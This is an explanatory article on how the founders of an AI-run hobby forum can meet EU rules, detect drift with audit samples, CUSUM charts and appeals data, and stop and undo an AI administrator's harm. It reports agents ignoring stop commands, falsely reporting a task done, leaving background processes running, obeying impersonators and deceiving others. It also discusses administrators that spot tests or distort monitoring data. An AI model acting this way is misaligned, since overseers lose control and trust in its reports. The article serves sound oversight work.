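Article 19, which EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors* reproduces, exempts micro and small enterprises from the complaints rule and nearly all of the rest of its section. In EU law, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A firm keeps the exemption for twelve months after it outgrows that status, but platforms that the EU has designated as very large are never exempt.

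The size of the community doesn't otherwise matter, so the radio forum, with three founders and 50,000 members, is almost certainly exempt. A firm that replaces its moderators with an AI administrator employs fewer people, which could help it stay below the limit if its income is modest. The platforms with the fewest human staff may therefore have no duty to put a human in charge of complaints.

Article 12, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, requires providers to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, with no exemption for small firms. An expelled member could use this to reach a person, but the article does not oblige that person to reconsider the expulsion.

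Data protection law may require human intervention in some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions the right to it in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A ban that destroys someone's business, as the Hansons' could have, might qualify, but removing a post about a radio would not.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out a more detailed duty of human oversight, but it applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including employment, policing, migration and the courts, but not ordinary community moderation. An employer that used a staff forum to assess its workers could still come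 under the employment rules, however, and the list also includes systems intended to influence elections.

Removing human supervision from a forum's AI administrator would not by itself make the system high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, and the degree of human involvement matters only when a provider seeks an exemption for a minor or preparatory task.

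Even systems on the list do not have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Union adopted in July, amended the AI Act. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when the rules for the listed uses begin to apply.

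## How can overseers detect drift in an AI-run community?

The founders of the radio forum can overrule their AI administrator only if they find out that something is wrong. They can read a few hundred of its 10,000 daily decisions, so they have to choose carefully which to read and what to compare them with.

### The charter as the standard

Suppose the administrator normally removes 1,000 posts a day, 20 of them wrongfully. It then amends its working rules to forbid all discussion of live circuits, which adds 150 removals a day. An auditor who checks removals against the current working rules will approve all 150. An auditor who checks them against the charter will find 170 wrongful removals among 1,150, or about 15%. The first method gives the administrator a better score when it applies the bad rule more consistently.

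Auditors need a copy of the charter that the administrator cannot edit. To limit automation bias, they should judge each post before they see the administrator's verdict. The charter will not clearly cover some posts. The founders can mark those as unclear and decide them together, so that the error rate does not depend on who was checking that day.

The standard can also move without anyone editing a document. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) warn that schemes for tracking death rates among surgeons' patients can miss small, gradual changes if they keep updating their estimate of acceptable performance. If wrongful removals on the forum rose from 2% by 0.2 percentage points a month, no month would look much worse than the one before, but after two years the rate would be 6.8%.

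For the same reason, the founders should compare the working rules with the charter itself and not with last month's version, because forty small amendments may each look harmless next to the previous text. They can decide the right outcome for 200 old posts at the start, then run those posts through the current rules every month. Because the posts stay the same, a changed verdict points to a change in the rules, the administrator's memory or the model, or to chance if the model sometimes answers the same question differently. This check finds only problems that the 200 posts cover.

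### How many decisions to check

An *audit sample* is a random set of decisions that people judge again against the charter. Suppose the founders accept a wrongful-removal rate of 2% and want to know if it has doubled to 4%. They are willing to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want a 90% chance of noticing a real doubling. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula for the number of decisions they need:

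n = {[1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀)}²

Here p₀ is the acceptable rate and p₁ is the rate they want to detect. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 90% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04, n is 580, or six days of work at 100 removals a day. The founders would expect about 12 wrongful removals in the sample at the old rate and 23 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 18 or more.

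NIST also gives a correction for errors coming in whole numbers, which adds 1/(p₁ − p₀), or 50, and brings the total to 630. Smaller changes take many more removals to detect. The founders would need about 2,000, or 20 days' worth, to distinguish 2% from 3%.

The size of the community hardly affects these numbers. A platform that removes a million posts a day still needs a sample of about 580 removals to answer the same question, although it would need a separate sample for each language or topic it wanted to check. But a small forum that removes ten posts a day would take two months to accumulate 580 removals, even if its founders checked every one.

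The formula assumes that the auditors are always right. Suppose instead that they judge 95% of cases correctly. At a true rate of 2%, they would label 6.8% of removals as wrongful, most of them mistakenly. At a true rate of 4%, they would label 8.6%. Distinguishing those two figures takes about 1,850 removals, more than three times as many as with perfect auditors. If a second founder independently rechecks only the removals that the first called wrongful, about seven a day, the number needed falls to roughly 700.

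### Keeping a running total

A fixed sample produces a result only when it is complete. If the administrator gets worse halfway through, the good decisions from the first half dilute the bad ones from the second. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, avoids this by updating a score after every audited decision. E. S. Page developed it in 1954 for factories, and doctors later used it to monitor surgery.

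X(t) = max(0, X(t − 1) + W)

X is the running total, which starts at zero, and W depends on the latest decision:

- wrongful removal: W = ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693
- correct removal: W = ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021

Each W is the logarithm of the result's probability at an error rate of 4% divided by its probability at 2%. About 34 correct removals cancel out one wrongful removal. The total never falls below zero, so a good year can't offset a bad month that follows it. The founders raise the alarm when the total reaches 5, which means the results since the total was last zero are about 150 times as likely at 4% as at 2%.

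If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm comes after about 540 audited removals when the total starts at zero, or about 490 when it starts at its usual level slightly above zero. At 100 audits a day, that takes roughly five days. A step-by-step calculation of the kind that Steiner and colleagues describe gives one false alarm about every 29,000 audited removals, or every nine or ten months. A common shortcut gives one every 22,000, but it doesn't account for the total usually jumping past 5 instead of landing on it.

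Repeating the fixed test of 580 removals would produce a false alarm about every four months. It would also take longer to detect a doubling, more than 600 removals on average, because the change could begin partway through a batch. The ban on live circuits would be much easier to detect. With 15% of removals wrongful, the total would typically reach 5 after about 60 audited removals, within the first day.

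Both methods can give misleading results when the kinds of posts people write change. Suppose a spam attack adds 1,000 easy, correct removals a day while wrongful removals double from 20 to 40. The share of removals that are wrongful stays at 2%, although the administrator has become worse at everything except spam. Steiner and colleagues found the same problem at a British heart surgery centre. On an ordinary chart, trainee surgeons looked better than their colleagues and an experienced surgeon looked worse. The trainees had operated on easier patients, and both signals disappeared once the researchers adjusted for that.

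They solved this by weighting each result according to the patient's risk before the operation. On the forum, if p is the usual chance of error for a given type of case, the weights for detecting a doubling of the odds of error are ln[2/(1 + p)] for a wrongful removal and ln[1/(1 + p)] for a correct one. For disputed jokes, where p might be 20%, these are 0.51 and −0.18. For obvious spam, with p at 0.1%, they are 0.69 and −0.001, so it would take about 180 correct spam removals to lower the total as much as one correct removal of a disputed joke.

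This works only if someone other than the administrator rates the difficulty. Steiner and colleagues point out that surgeons could, knowingly or not, overstate their patients' risk and so always seem to do better than expected. An administrator that labelled most of its removals "borderline" would also seem to do better than it had.

An alarm does not identify the cause either. When deaths trigger an alarm, Steiner and colleagues recommend that an informed but independent assessor examine them. The founders would have about twenty wrongful removals to read, and if most concerned live circuits, they would know which rule to examine.

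### Posts left alone, and rare harms

To find missed violations, the founders need to sample the posts that the administrator left up as well as those it removed. A sample of removals can only reveal wrongful removals, so an administrator that removed nothing would have a perfect record even as the forum filled with spam. If 100 of the roughly 9,000 posts left up each day break the charter, the violation rate is 1.1%, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 1,070 checks.

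Taking one sample from all 10,000 decisions would be less efficient. About 90 of every 100 sampled decisions would be to leave a post alone, so the founders would need two months to see 580 removals. Neither sample shows whether the administrator moves posts to the bottom of the page without good reason. To find out, auditors would have to look at some low-ranked posts and check whether the charter justifies their position.

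Random samples are of little use for detecting rare harms. According to the trade site Process Excellence Network, if 300 sampled items all pass a pass-or-fail test, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. (At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 300 passes in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) That rate is low enough for clumsy removals, but a forum that left up potentially fatal advice in 1% of its decisions would be very dangerous.

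Suppose the administrator leaves up such advice once every 100,000 decisions, or about every ten days. A random sample of 100 decisions a day would include a case about once every 1,000 days. If 200 posts a day mention mains voltage or capacitors, and these include nearly all the dangerous advice, the founders could find almost every case by reading those 200. They could also review every expulsion and permanent deletion, since these are few and hard to undo.

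A targeted sample finds harms but can't measure how common they are overall, because the founders chose posts that were likely to be bad. It also misses whatever its designers didn't think of. For example, a filter for electrical terms won't catch a post that recommends a poisonous cleaning fluid. The founders still need the random samples, and they should choose the search terms themselves.

### Appeals as an early warning

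Members who appeal do some of the auditors' work for them. Suppose, as before, that half of those affected by a wrongful removal appeal, compared with 5% of the rest. With 1,000 removals a day, the appeals would look like this:

| Wrongful removals | Wrongly treated members who appeal | Appeals a day | Justified appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 50% | 59 | 10 (17%) |
| 40 (4%) | 50% | 68 | 20 (29%) |
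| 40 (4%) | 25% | 58 | 10 (17%) |

The founders could tell the first row from the second by judging about 93 appeals, less than two days' worth, or 580 randomly chosen removals. But in the third row, wrongly treated members have lost faith in appeals and file half as many. The appeal figures then almost match the first row's, even though the administrator makes twice as many mistakes. A random sample of removals would still reveal the problem. Appeals are therefore a good early warning, but a low number of them isn't evidence that the administrator is making few mistakes.

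The founders, or someone else independent of the administrator, have to judge the appeals. Users in the European Union can already take a dispute with a platform to an independent body if they are dissatisfied with the result of their appeal to the platform itself. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, the independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

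One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms and gives more detail in its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. The table shows the cases in which the Centre could see the content.

| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
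|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A reported post that stayed up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

People take a dispute this far only if they feel strongly about it, so none of these percentages measures the platform's overall error rate. But they show that outsiders can find many mistakes that a platform's own process left in place, including missed violations. A Slovak group, digiQ, submitted posts that attacked Roma, migrants and others, mostly in Slovak. The Centre found against the platform in 84% of the cases it could review.

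The default rulings show how a platform can weaken independent review by not sending the evidence. Counting them as reversals would give an overturn rate of 88%, which mostly reflects missing files. The problem was worst for account suspensions, the kind of decision at issue in Meta's wrongful bans. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody can tell whether those few cases were typical, so the 35% is weak evidence about the rest.

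Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the period covered by its next report, October 2025 to September 2026, the Centre overturned about three-quarters of the platform decisions it could review, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Platforms may have got worse, but the mix of cases also changed. The Centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025, and it overturned the platform's decision in 80% of its first 45 rulings on scams that platforms had left up.

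The number of disputes depends on fees and forms as well as on moderation mistakes. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, note that all eleven dispute bodies are free for users and that platforms pay whatever the outcome. They argue that this rewards quantity over quality. By contrast, EU DisinfoLab's *Your report is important to us* accuses platforms of designing long and burdensome forms to discourage reports of illegal content. Meta has since promised to make reports and appeals easier, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If it does, reports and appeals will probably rise even if its moderation stays the same.

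Independent review is also slow. The Centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision. The radio forum keeps backups for 90 days, so a wait that long would leave the founders only 25 days to stop the problem and restore the posts.

### Members who leave

Some members will leave without appealing. Suppose 1% of the forum's 50,000 members, or 500 people, normally leave each month. If half of its 500 most active critics also leave, departures rise to about 750, or 1.5% of the membership, which the founders could mistake for a seasonal lull. But the departure rate among those critics has risen from 1% to about 50%. The founders would see this only if they counted departures separately for groups the charter is meant to protect, such as people who have criticised the moderation or appealed against a removal.

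Tracking more groups produces more false alarms. If the founders watch 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, there is a 64% chance of at least one that month. They could watch fewer groups or require stronger evidence for each. They should also count expulsions separately from voluntary departures, and treat a regular who has stopped posting as a possible departure, since few people close their accounts when they leave.

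The founders can't tell from departure figures why people left. They could ask, but the answers will be hard to turn into a percentage. Suppose 250 people leave, 50 answer a survey, and 40 of those blame the moderation. The true share could be anywhere from 16%, if nobody else left for that reason, to 96%, if all the people who didn't answer did. A survey is more useful for finding specific problems. If a former member writes "you banned all talk of live circuits", the founders can look up the rule and check the story against the log. These signals are easy to collect, but they come only after members have gone.

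### The Agent World Indicators

Akkil and colleagues, who ran the five simulated towns, propose a broader set of measurements called the Agent World Indicators. They describe it as a deliberately partial scorecard and give guide values for some of the measurements.

| Indicator | What it measures | Guide value |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Agents alive after 15 days, and new agents | At least the original 10 |
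| Public order | Punches, thefts and arson | None |
| Voting | Share of votes in favour | 55–85% |
| Places | Share of buildings that at least three agents visited | None |
| Tools | Share of lawful tools that at least three agents used | None |
| Public writing | Blog and billboard posts | None |
| Relationships | Declared ties, their variety and their evenness (each from 0 to 1) | Above 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75 |
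| Economy | Inequality of credits (Gini coefficient, from 0 to 1), and credits given per agent per day | Below 0.40, and above 1 |
| Constitution | Articles added | Above zero |
| Soft violations | Lies, bribes and similar acts that records confirm | None |
| New tools | Tools that agents created | None |

The guide values are a poor way to tell good towns from bad ones. The Claude town had no crime and no deaths, but it missed every guide value for voting, relationships and the economy. The Gemini town had hundreds of crimes, yet it met the guide values for voting, declared ties (0.48) and credits passed around (1.4 per agent per day). Akkil and colleagues present the values as aids to interpretation and don't claim to have tested them against outcomes.

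Several indicators measure how busy a community is, but Moltbook was busy even while it was flooded with spam. None of the indicators compares behaviour with a charter, so they can show that a community has changed but not whether its founders would object. The scorecard is still a useful reminder to check several things at once, since the Claude town's clean crime record did not reveal the deception there.

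The work on soft violations shows why anyone who uses a language model to search a forum's log needs to check its findings against records of what happened. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but the records from all five towns confirmed only two traded votes and no completed bribes.

Second, overseers should make the monitor's failures visible. The software sent actions to the model in batches of 50, and when a batch failed, the software recorded all 50 actions as innocent. The Claude and Grok towns each lost four batches this way, and the Gemini town lost one. A forum's monitor should report such actions as unchecked, because otherwise a monitoring failure will look like good behavior by the administrator.

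Akkil and colleagues also say that the towns differed visibly within the first week, which they take as a sign that early warning is possible. By the seventh day, their software had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini town, 127 in the mixed town and none in the Claude town. But by then every agent in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns was dead or about to die, so some of the visible differences were already the final outcome. The number of flags was also of little use in predicting which towns would survive, since the GPT-5-mini town had only 23.

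The comparison uses one run per town, and the researchers looked for early differences after they knew how each town had ended. A proper test would set a rule in advance, for example "more than 100 flags in the first week means trouble", and apply it to new runs. A good first week still wouldn't guarantee honesty later, since the Claude town's deceptions came late. Founders could reasonably watch a new administrator more closely in its first week, but they should keep watching afterward.

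### Predicting violations before they happen

All the methods so far detect harm after it has begun. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) try to predict harm from a series of actions that each look safe but together cause it. For example, an agent reads customer records, saves a summary and emails it outside the company.

Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers ran an agent 357 times on 40 simulated office and programming tasks and counted how often it moved from each level to every other. These counts give a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current state. The monitor uses it to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps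 and raises an alarm if that chance is too high.

The test set had 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation. The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged one step at a time caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

A much simpler rule would probably have matched these figures. In the full set of runs, the agent committed a violation in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks, but in only 6 of the 157 technical tasks. A monitor could ignore what the agent did and flag every communication and data-handling task. In a test set with the same proportions, it would catch about 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flag about 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), the same as the published results. The test therefore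 can't show that following the agent's steps adds anything to knowing the type of task.

The evaluation of the monitor is also partly circular, because Dhodapkar and Pishori used much the same rules to decide which runs contained a violation as the monitor uses to assess risk. Those rules depend on which tool the agent used, not on what it wrote, so an email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed all private details from it. On a forum, fair and wrongful removals use the same tool, so this monitor could not distinguish them. It might help detect other actions, such as an administrator reading members' private messages and then contacting an outside service.

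The paper's claim that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised follows largely from how its model works. The levels for data and tools can rise but never fall, each level has some chance of leading to a violation, and an agent can't return from a violation. In this model, an agent that runs forever must reach a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop.

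False alarms would also be a bigger problem on a forum than in a test where half the runs go wrong. If 1% of 10,000 tasks contained a violation, a monitor with the published accuracy would catch about 95 of the 100 violations but raise nearly 1,170 false alarms. Only about one alarm in thirteen would be real.

### When the administrator controls the evidence

All these signals depend on data that the AI administrator may itself collect. The AI could distort the data without intending to deceive anyone, for instance by counting complaints as abuse.

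| Signal | How the administrator could distort it | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| Audit samples | Omits cases, or supplies a summary in place of the post | The server copies every post and decision to storage that the administrator can't change |
| Appeals | Rejects them as abuse before anyone reads them | A copy of each appeal goes straight to the founders |
| Departures | Lists expelled members as inactive | The founders keep their own dated copies of the member list |
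| Rule changes | Describes a major change as a minor edit | The software sends the founders the full text of every change |
| Surveys | Chooses whom to ask | The founders hold former members' addresses |
| Activity indicators | Promotes posts that start quarrels | The founders judge some of the activity against the charter |
| Risk monitors | Describes a risky task as a technical one | The software classifies tasks by the tools and data they involve |

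The founders also need to check that the records are complete. If the server received 10,412 posts yesterday but the decision log covers only 10,300, they should find out what happened to the other 112 before calculating any error rate.

Tests can understate the administrator's error rate if it recognises them. Suppose the founders write 100 posts with known right answers and submit them from new accounts. A capable model could notice that these accounts have no history or friends on the forum and that their posts sit exactly on the charter's boundaries, and then take more care. If it recognised 80% of the test posts and judged all of those correctly, but made mistakes on 10% of everything else, the test would show a 2% error rate when the rate on ordinary posts was 10%. The monthly check with 200 old posts has the same weakness, particularly if the posts mention old news or the administrator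 remembers them from last time.

A sample drawn afterwards from live decisions largely avoids this problem. When the administrator decides a case, nobody has yet chosen which cases to audit, so it can't take extra care with those. The founders should pick the cases using random numbers that the administrator can't see. They should do this only after the server has stored the decisions and the reasons for them, so that the administrator can't improve its explanations once it knows which ones they will read. They should also vary the days they check, in case it learns that nobody checks on weekends.

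On paper, the three founders could manage this workload. A hundred removals, a hundred posts left alone and about sixty appeals make about 260 cases a day, and the founders could review 270 if each spent half an hour, although difficult cases will take longer. They would still need some planted tests for rare dangers, because a sample of live posts can include instructions that could electrocute someone only if somebody has posted them.

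## How can overseers stop an AI-run community and undo the damage?

Once the founders of the radio forum learn that their AI administrator has drifted, they have to stop the harm and then repair it. How much they can repair depends largely on how they prepared, because some actions leave nothing to restore from.

### Which actions people can undo

Hidden and deleted posts look the same to readers, but a founder can restore a hidden post with a click and needs a backup to restore a deleted one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the person who wants it back can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. If the administrator publishes a member's home address, the third condition fails as soon as an outsider reads the address, however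 good the backups are.

| Action | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a post, or moving it down the page | Show it again | Readers missed it in the meantime |
| Amending a working rule | Restore the earlier text | All the decisions that relied on the amendment |
| Deleting a post | Copy it from a backup, within 90 days | A gap in the conversation |
| Expelling a member | Reopen the account | The member may not come back |
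| Publishing private data | Impossible | Copies that nobody can trace |

An action that is easy to undo can still do serious harm. If the administrator hides an urgent warning about a capacitor, a founder can restore the warning in a second, but somebody may have touched the capacitor before then.

Many of the tools that AI agents use have effects that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and put 115 of the 203 that change anything in the strictest class, which includes tools that send content to outsiders. The researchers made these draft ratings with the help of AI. When one of them rated a sample again, also with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched and 67 were stricter than before, so the exact share is unreliable.

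*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that developers classify actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for any whose effects cannot be remedied later. However, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that a policy of this general kind would have interrupted a person 1,904 times. It is often better to replace such an action with one that people can undo. For example, if the administrator can only hide posts, and the server deletes hidden posts after 30 days, the founders do not have to approve any deletions.

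### Limits to set in advance

Software limits worked better than advice or punishment on Moltbook and in the CoordX town, so the founders should make these limits hard constraints wherever they can.

A *delay* gives overseers time to reverse an action before it becomes permanent. If the administrator hides a post for 30 days before deleting it, and backups last another 90 days, the founders have about 120 days to restore it. An expulsion could likewise begin as a suspension and become final after two weeks. Only the irreversible step should wait. If someone posts a member's address, the administrator should still hide the post at once.

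Some preparations for undoing an action have to be made before it is taken. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes software for teams of agents, points out that deleting a database destroys the information needed to rebuild it. Its tools therefore save that information first and come with a script that reverses the action. The forum's server could likewise save a member's posts, private messages and seniority before an expulsion.

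A *cap* limits how much damage the administrator can do before anyone reacts:

most members lost = daily cap × (days to notice + days to stop)

If the AI administrator can expel at most ten members a day, and the founders check once a week and need a day to act, the community loses at most 80 members before they step in. Without a cap, the administrator could expel all 500 of the forum's critics in an afternoon. The cap should count only people who have been members for more than a month, so that it doesn't slow the removal of spammers if 2,000 fake accounts join at once. It should also cover long suspensions and mutes.

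Rule changes can *lapse* unless a person confirms them. An amendment would take effect at once, as it does under the founders' current switch, but the old rule would return if no founder confirmed the change within 14 days. In the earlier example, nobody noticed the ban on live circuits for four months, and it led to about 18,000 removals. With a 14-day limit, it would have led to about 2,100.

The administrator might pass the same amendment again the day after it lapses, perhaps in different words. To prevent this, the software could lock that part of the rules until a founder unlocks it. A useful rule, such as one against a new scam, might also lapse while the founders are on holiday, but that seems a minor drawback.

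The administrator's account should be able to add to the logs and backups but never change or delete them. Each log entry should list the rule and the past cases behind the decision. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends such links because anyone who discovers a bad record can then find the limited set of decisions that relied on it. Of the stages of managing an agent's memory, rollback appeared least often in the 435 works it covers. The founders should restore a backup to a spare server twice a year, since two of them have never done it.

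At least two founders should hold the passwords for the hosting, the domain name and the account with the company that supplies the AI model. The recovery email for these accounts should not be hosted on the forum's server. With the domain name and a backup, the founders could rebuild the forum elsewhere, and members would find it at the old address.

### Stopping the administrator

Suppose the founders have set up all of this except the expiry of amendments. An audit then reveals that the administrator has been applying two bad amendments for 30 days. One bans all talk of live circuits and causes 150 removals a day. The other treats complaints about the moderation as abuse and causes another 50. The administrator never exceeded its cap of ten expulsions a day, but it has expelled 300 critics.

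The founders should first suspend the powers that do the most damage: expelling members, amending rules and ruling on appeals. They should withdraw the AI administrator's server permissions rather than rely on telling it to stop, which may not work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her emails after weeks of working well in a test inbox. The agent continued despite repeated commands, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). She had to run to the computer that hosted it, as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

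Overseers also can't rely on an agent's report that it has stopped. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server and wide control of their own machines, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool to do this, so it reset its local email account and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

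Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding", but it had no way to mute itself and answered whenever somebody new addressed it. When a researcher asked it to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no set end and reported that the setup was complete. If the forum's administrator started programs like these, they could keep removing posts after the founders closed the main session.

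The founders can check the stop themselves in a few minutes:

- The administrator normally makes about seven decisions a minute, so ten quiet minutes in the server's log are good evidence that it has stopped.
- Its old login should fail.
- The server's list of scheduled jobs should contain nothing that the founders don't recognise.
- An obvious advertisement from a test account should stay up.

The experiment was designed to find weaknesses, so its results don't show how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues had also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent. The agents did sometimes follow instructions. After Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave the chat server, its owner said it could stay, and it agreed at once.

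Agents can also obey the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher copied the owner's display name and opened a new private chat with an agent named Ash, which then accepted orders to shut down and delete its memory files. A stop command should therefore require a password or key, since anyone can copy a name.

People also sometimes stop an agent unnecessarily. The owner of two agents saw them replying to each other endlessly, panicked and took one down, then later learned that a person had been prompting them. If the founders can pause the administrator without erasing anything, a false alarm does little harm, so they can act before they are certain.

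### What happens while the automation is off

The founders may be reluctant to stop the AI administrator completely, because spam and abuse will continue to arrive. The English-language Wikipedia, for example, uses a program called ClueBot NG to find and revert vandalism. Any volunteer with administrator rights can switch it off by changing one page to "False", according to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*.

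In the first half of 2011 the bot went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and found that reverting edits took almost twice as long. A smaller share of edits was reverted at first, but volunteers and other tools eventually dealt with the damaging ones. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) summarises the effect on readers as a doubling in views of vandalised articles.

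The radio forum would probably cope less well without its AI administrator than Wikipedia did without one tool, because Wikipedia still had volunteers who patrolled new edits every day. The forum's founders are out of practice and far too few to take over the administrator's work. They would do better to let it keep hiding obvious spam, since they can easily reverse that, and to hold posts from new accounts until a person approves them. If they don't trust it even with spam, they could close the forum to new posts for a day or two while they find volunteers.

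### Restoring the rules and saving the evidence

Next, the founders replace the working rules with the last version they confirmed. They should save it as a new version so that the administrator's amendments remain as evidence.

They also have to find every other source of the administrator's instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time. He added a list of banned members, and when he asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed them from the server. If the forum's administrator had a similar link in its notes, restoring the official rules would achieve very little.

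Overseers also need to restore the administrator's memory to its state before the drift, since an agent may infer a deleted rule again from its record of past removals. This is technically easy. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), people can always cut an agent's accumulated information back to an earlier point, but they can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world.

Before resetting the memory, the founders should copy it, along with the logs, appeals and member list, to storage that the administrator's account can't access. They should also turn off the automatic deletion of old backups. After 30 days of drift, the backup from the first day has only about 60 days left before it is deleted, and keeping it longer only takes some disk space.

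The founders should copy the wrongly removed posts back into the present forum, one thread at a time if necessary, because restoring the whole forum to its state 30 days ago would erase more than 200,000 legitimate posts. Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem on a small scale, with text files that an agent and then another writer had edited. Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original text but erased the later writer's work. A method that merged the versions reversed the agent's edit and kept the later writer's work if the two were in different paragraphs, but did not attempt the reversal if they overlapped.

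### Working through 300,000 decisions

In 30 days the administrator has made 300,000 decisions. Ten reviewers who each check 200 a day, or about two minutes per case in a seven-hour day, would need 150 days to check them all. Checking only the riskiest fifth, or 60,000 decisions, would take 30 days. They should begin with the cases where delay does the most harm.

| Cases, in order of urgency | Number | Time for ten reviewers |
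|---|---|---|
| Expulsions, at ten minutes each | 300 | Less than a day |
| Posts left up that mention mains voltage or capacitors | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
| Removals under the two bad amendments | 6,000 | 3 days |
| Other removals | 30,000 | 15 days |
| Suspensions, refused applications and reported posts left up | 20,700 | About 10 days |

The founders can find the 6,000 removals made under the bad amendments this quickly only because each log entry includes the rule applied. Otherwise, the reviewers would have to check all 36,000 removals, which would take 18 days.

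The founders could restore all 1,500 complaints about the moderation on the first day, without waiting for a reviewer, and deal with any threats among them afterwards. They should review the 4,500 posts about live circuits before restoring any, because some may contain advice that could electrocute someone, which the charter forbids.

Choosing the riskiest fifth leaves 240,000 decisions unchecked, so the founders need to know whether they chose well. They can find out by reviewing a random sample of 1,000 unchecked decisions. Suppose 9,000 of the 300,000 decisions were wrong and the chosen fifth contains 7,500 of them. About 0.6% of the rest would then be wrong, and the sample would contain about six mistakes. If it contained 30, its mistake rate would be 3%, the same as for all 300,000 decisions. The selection would then have been no better than chance, and the reviewers would have to choose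 again. Another AI system could help sort the queue, but it may miss the same kinds of mistakes as the administrator, which is another reason to take the sample.

Even the shorter review would take one person 300 days of work. If the three founders each worked half an hour a day and spent 20 seconds on each case, they would need more than seven months. But if 100 of the forum's 50,000 members each spent an hour a day checking 30 cases, they would finish in 20 days. The founders would have to show these members how to apply the charter, and should give some cases to two people to see whether they agree.

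### Inviting members back

The reviewers can rule on the 300 expulsions on the first day, so the founders can write to the wrongly expelled members almost immediately. They should explain what went wrong and reopen each account with its posts, messages and seniority intact, without asking the member to appeal. They should also write to members who left voluntarily soon after complaining or losing posts.

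If the administrator publicly accused somebody of abuse, the founders should publish a correction in the same place. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such steps *compensation*, meaning a second action that offsets an effect nobody can erase, such as a message that cancels a mistaken notification. It also argues that software should mark what it can't undo and never present everything as reversible. When the founders announce the repair, they should likewise tell members what can't be undone.

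The founders can't make anyone return. A member who has spent a month in another radio community may have new friends there, and if she stays away, the people who came to the forum for her advice lose it. Restoring an answer does little for someone who asked three weeks ago how to test a circuit and has since thrown the radio away. The founders also can't recall private data that someone has already copied, as on Moltbook. They should tell the people affected as soon as possible so that those people can at least protect themselves.

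### Returning the powers one at a time

Before the administrator gets any powers back, the founders should fix whatever let the drift continue, in this case by making amendments expire. They can then return one power at a time, so that if mistakes increase, they know which one to check. A sensible order would be hiding ordinary posts, then issuing warnings and short suspensions, then admitting members. The power to amend rules should come last.

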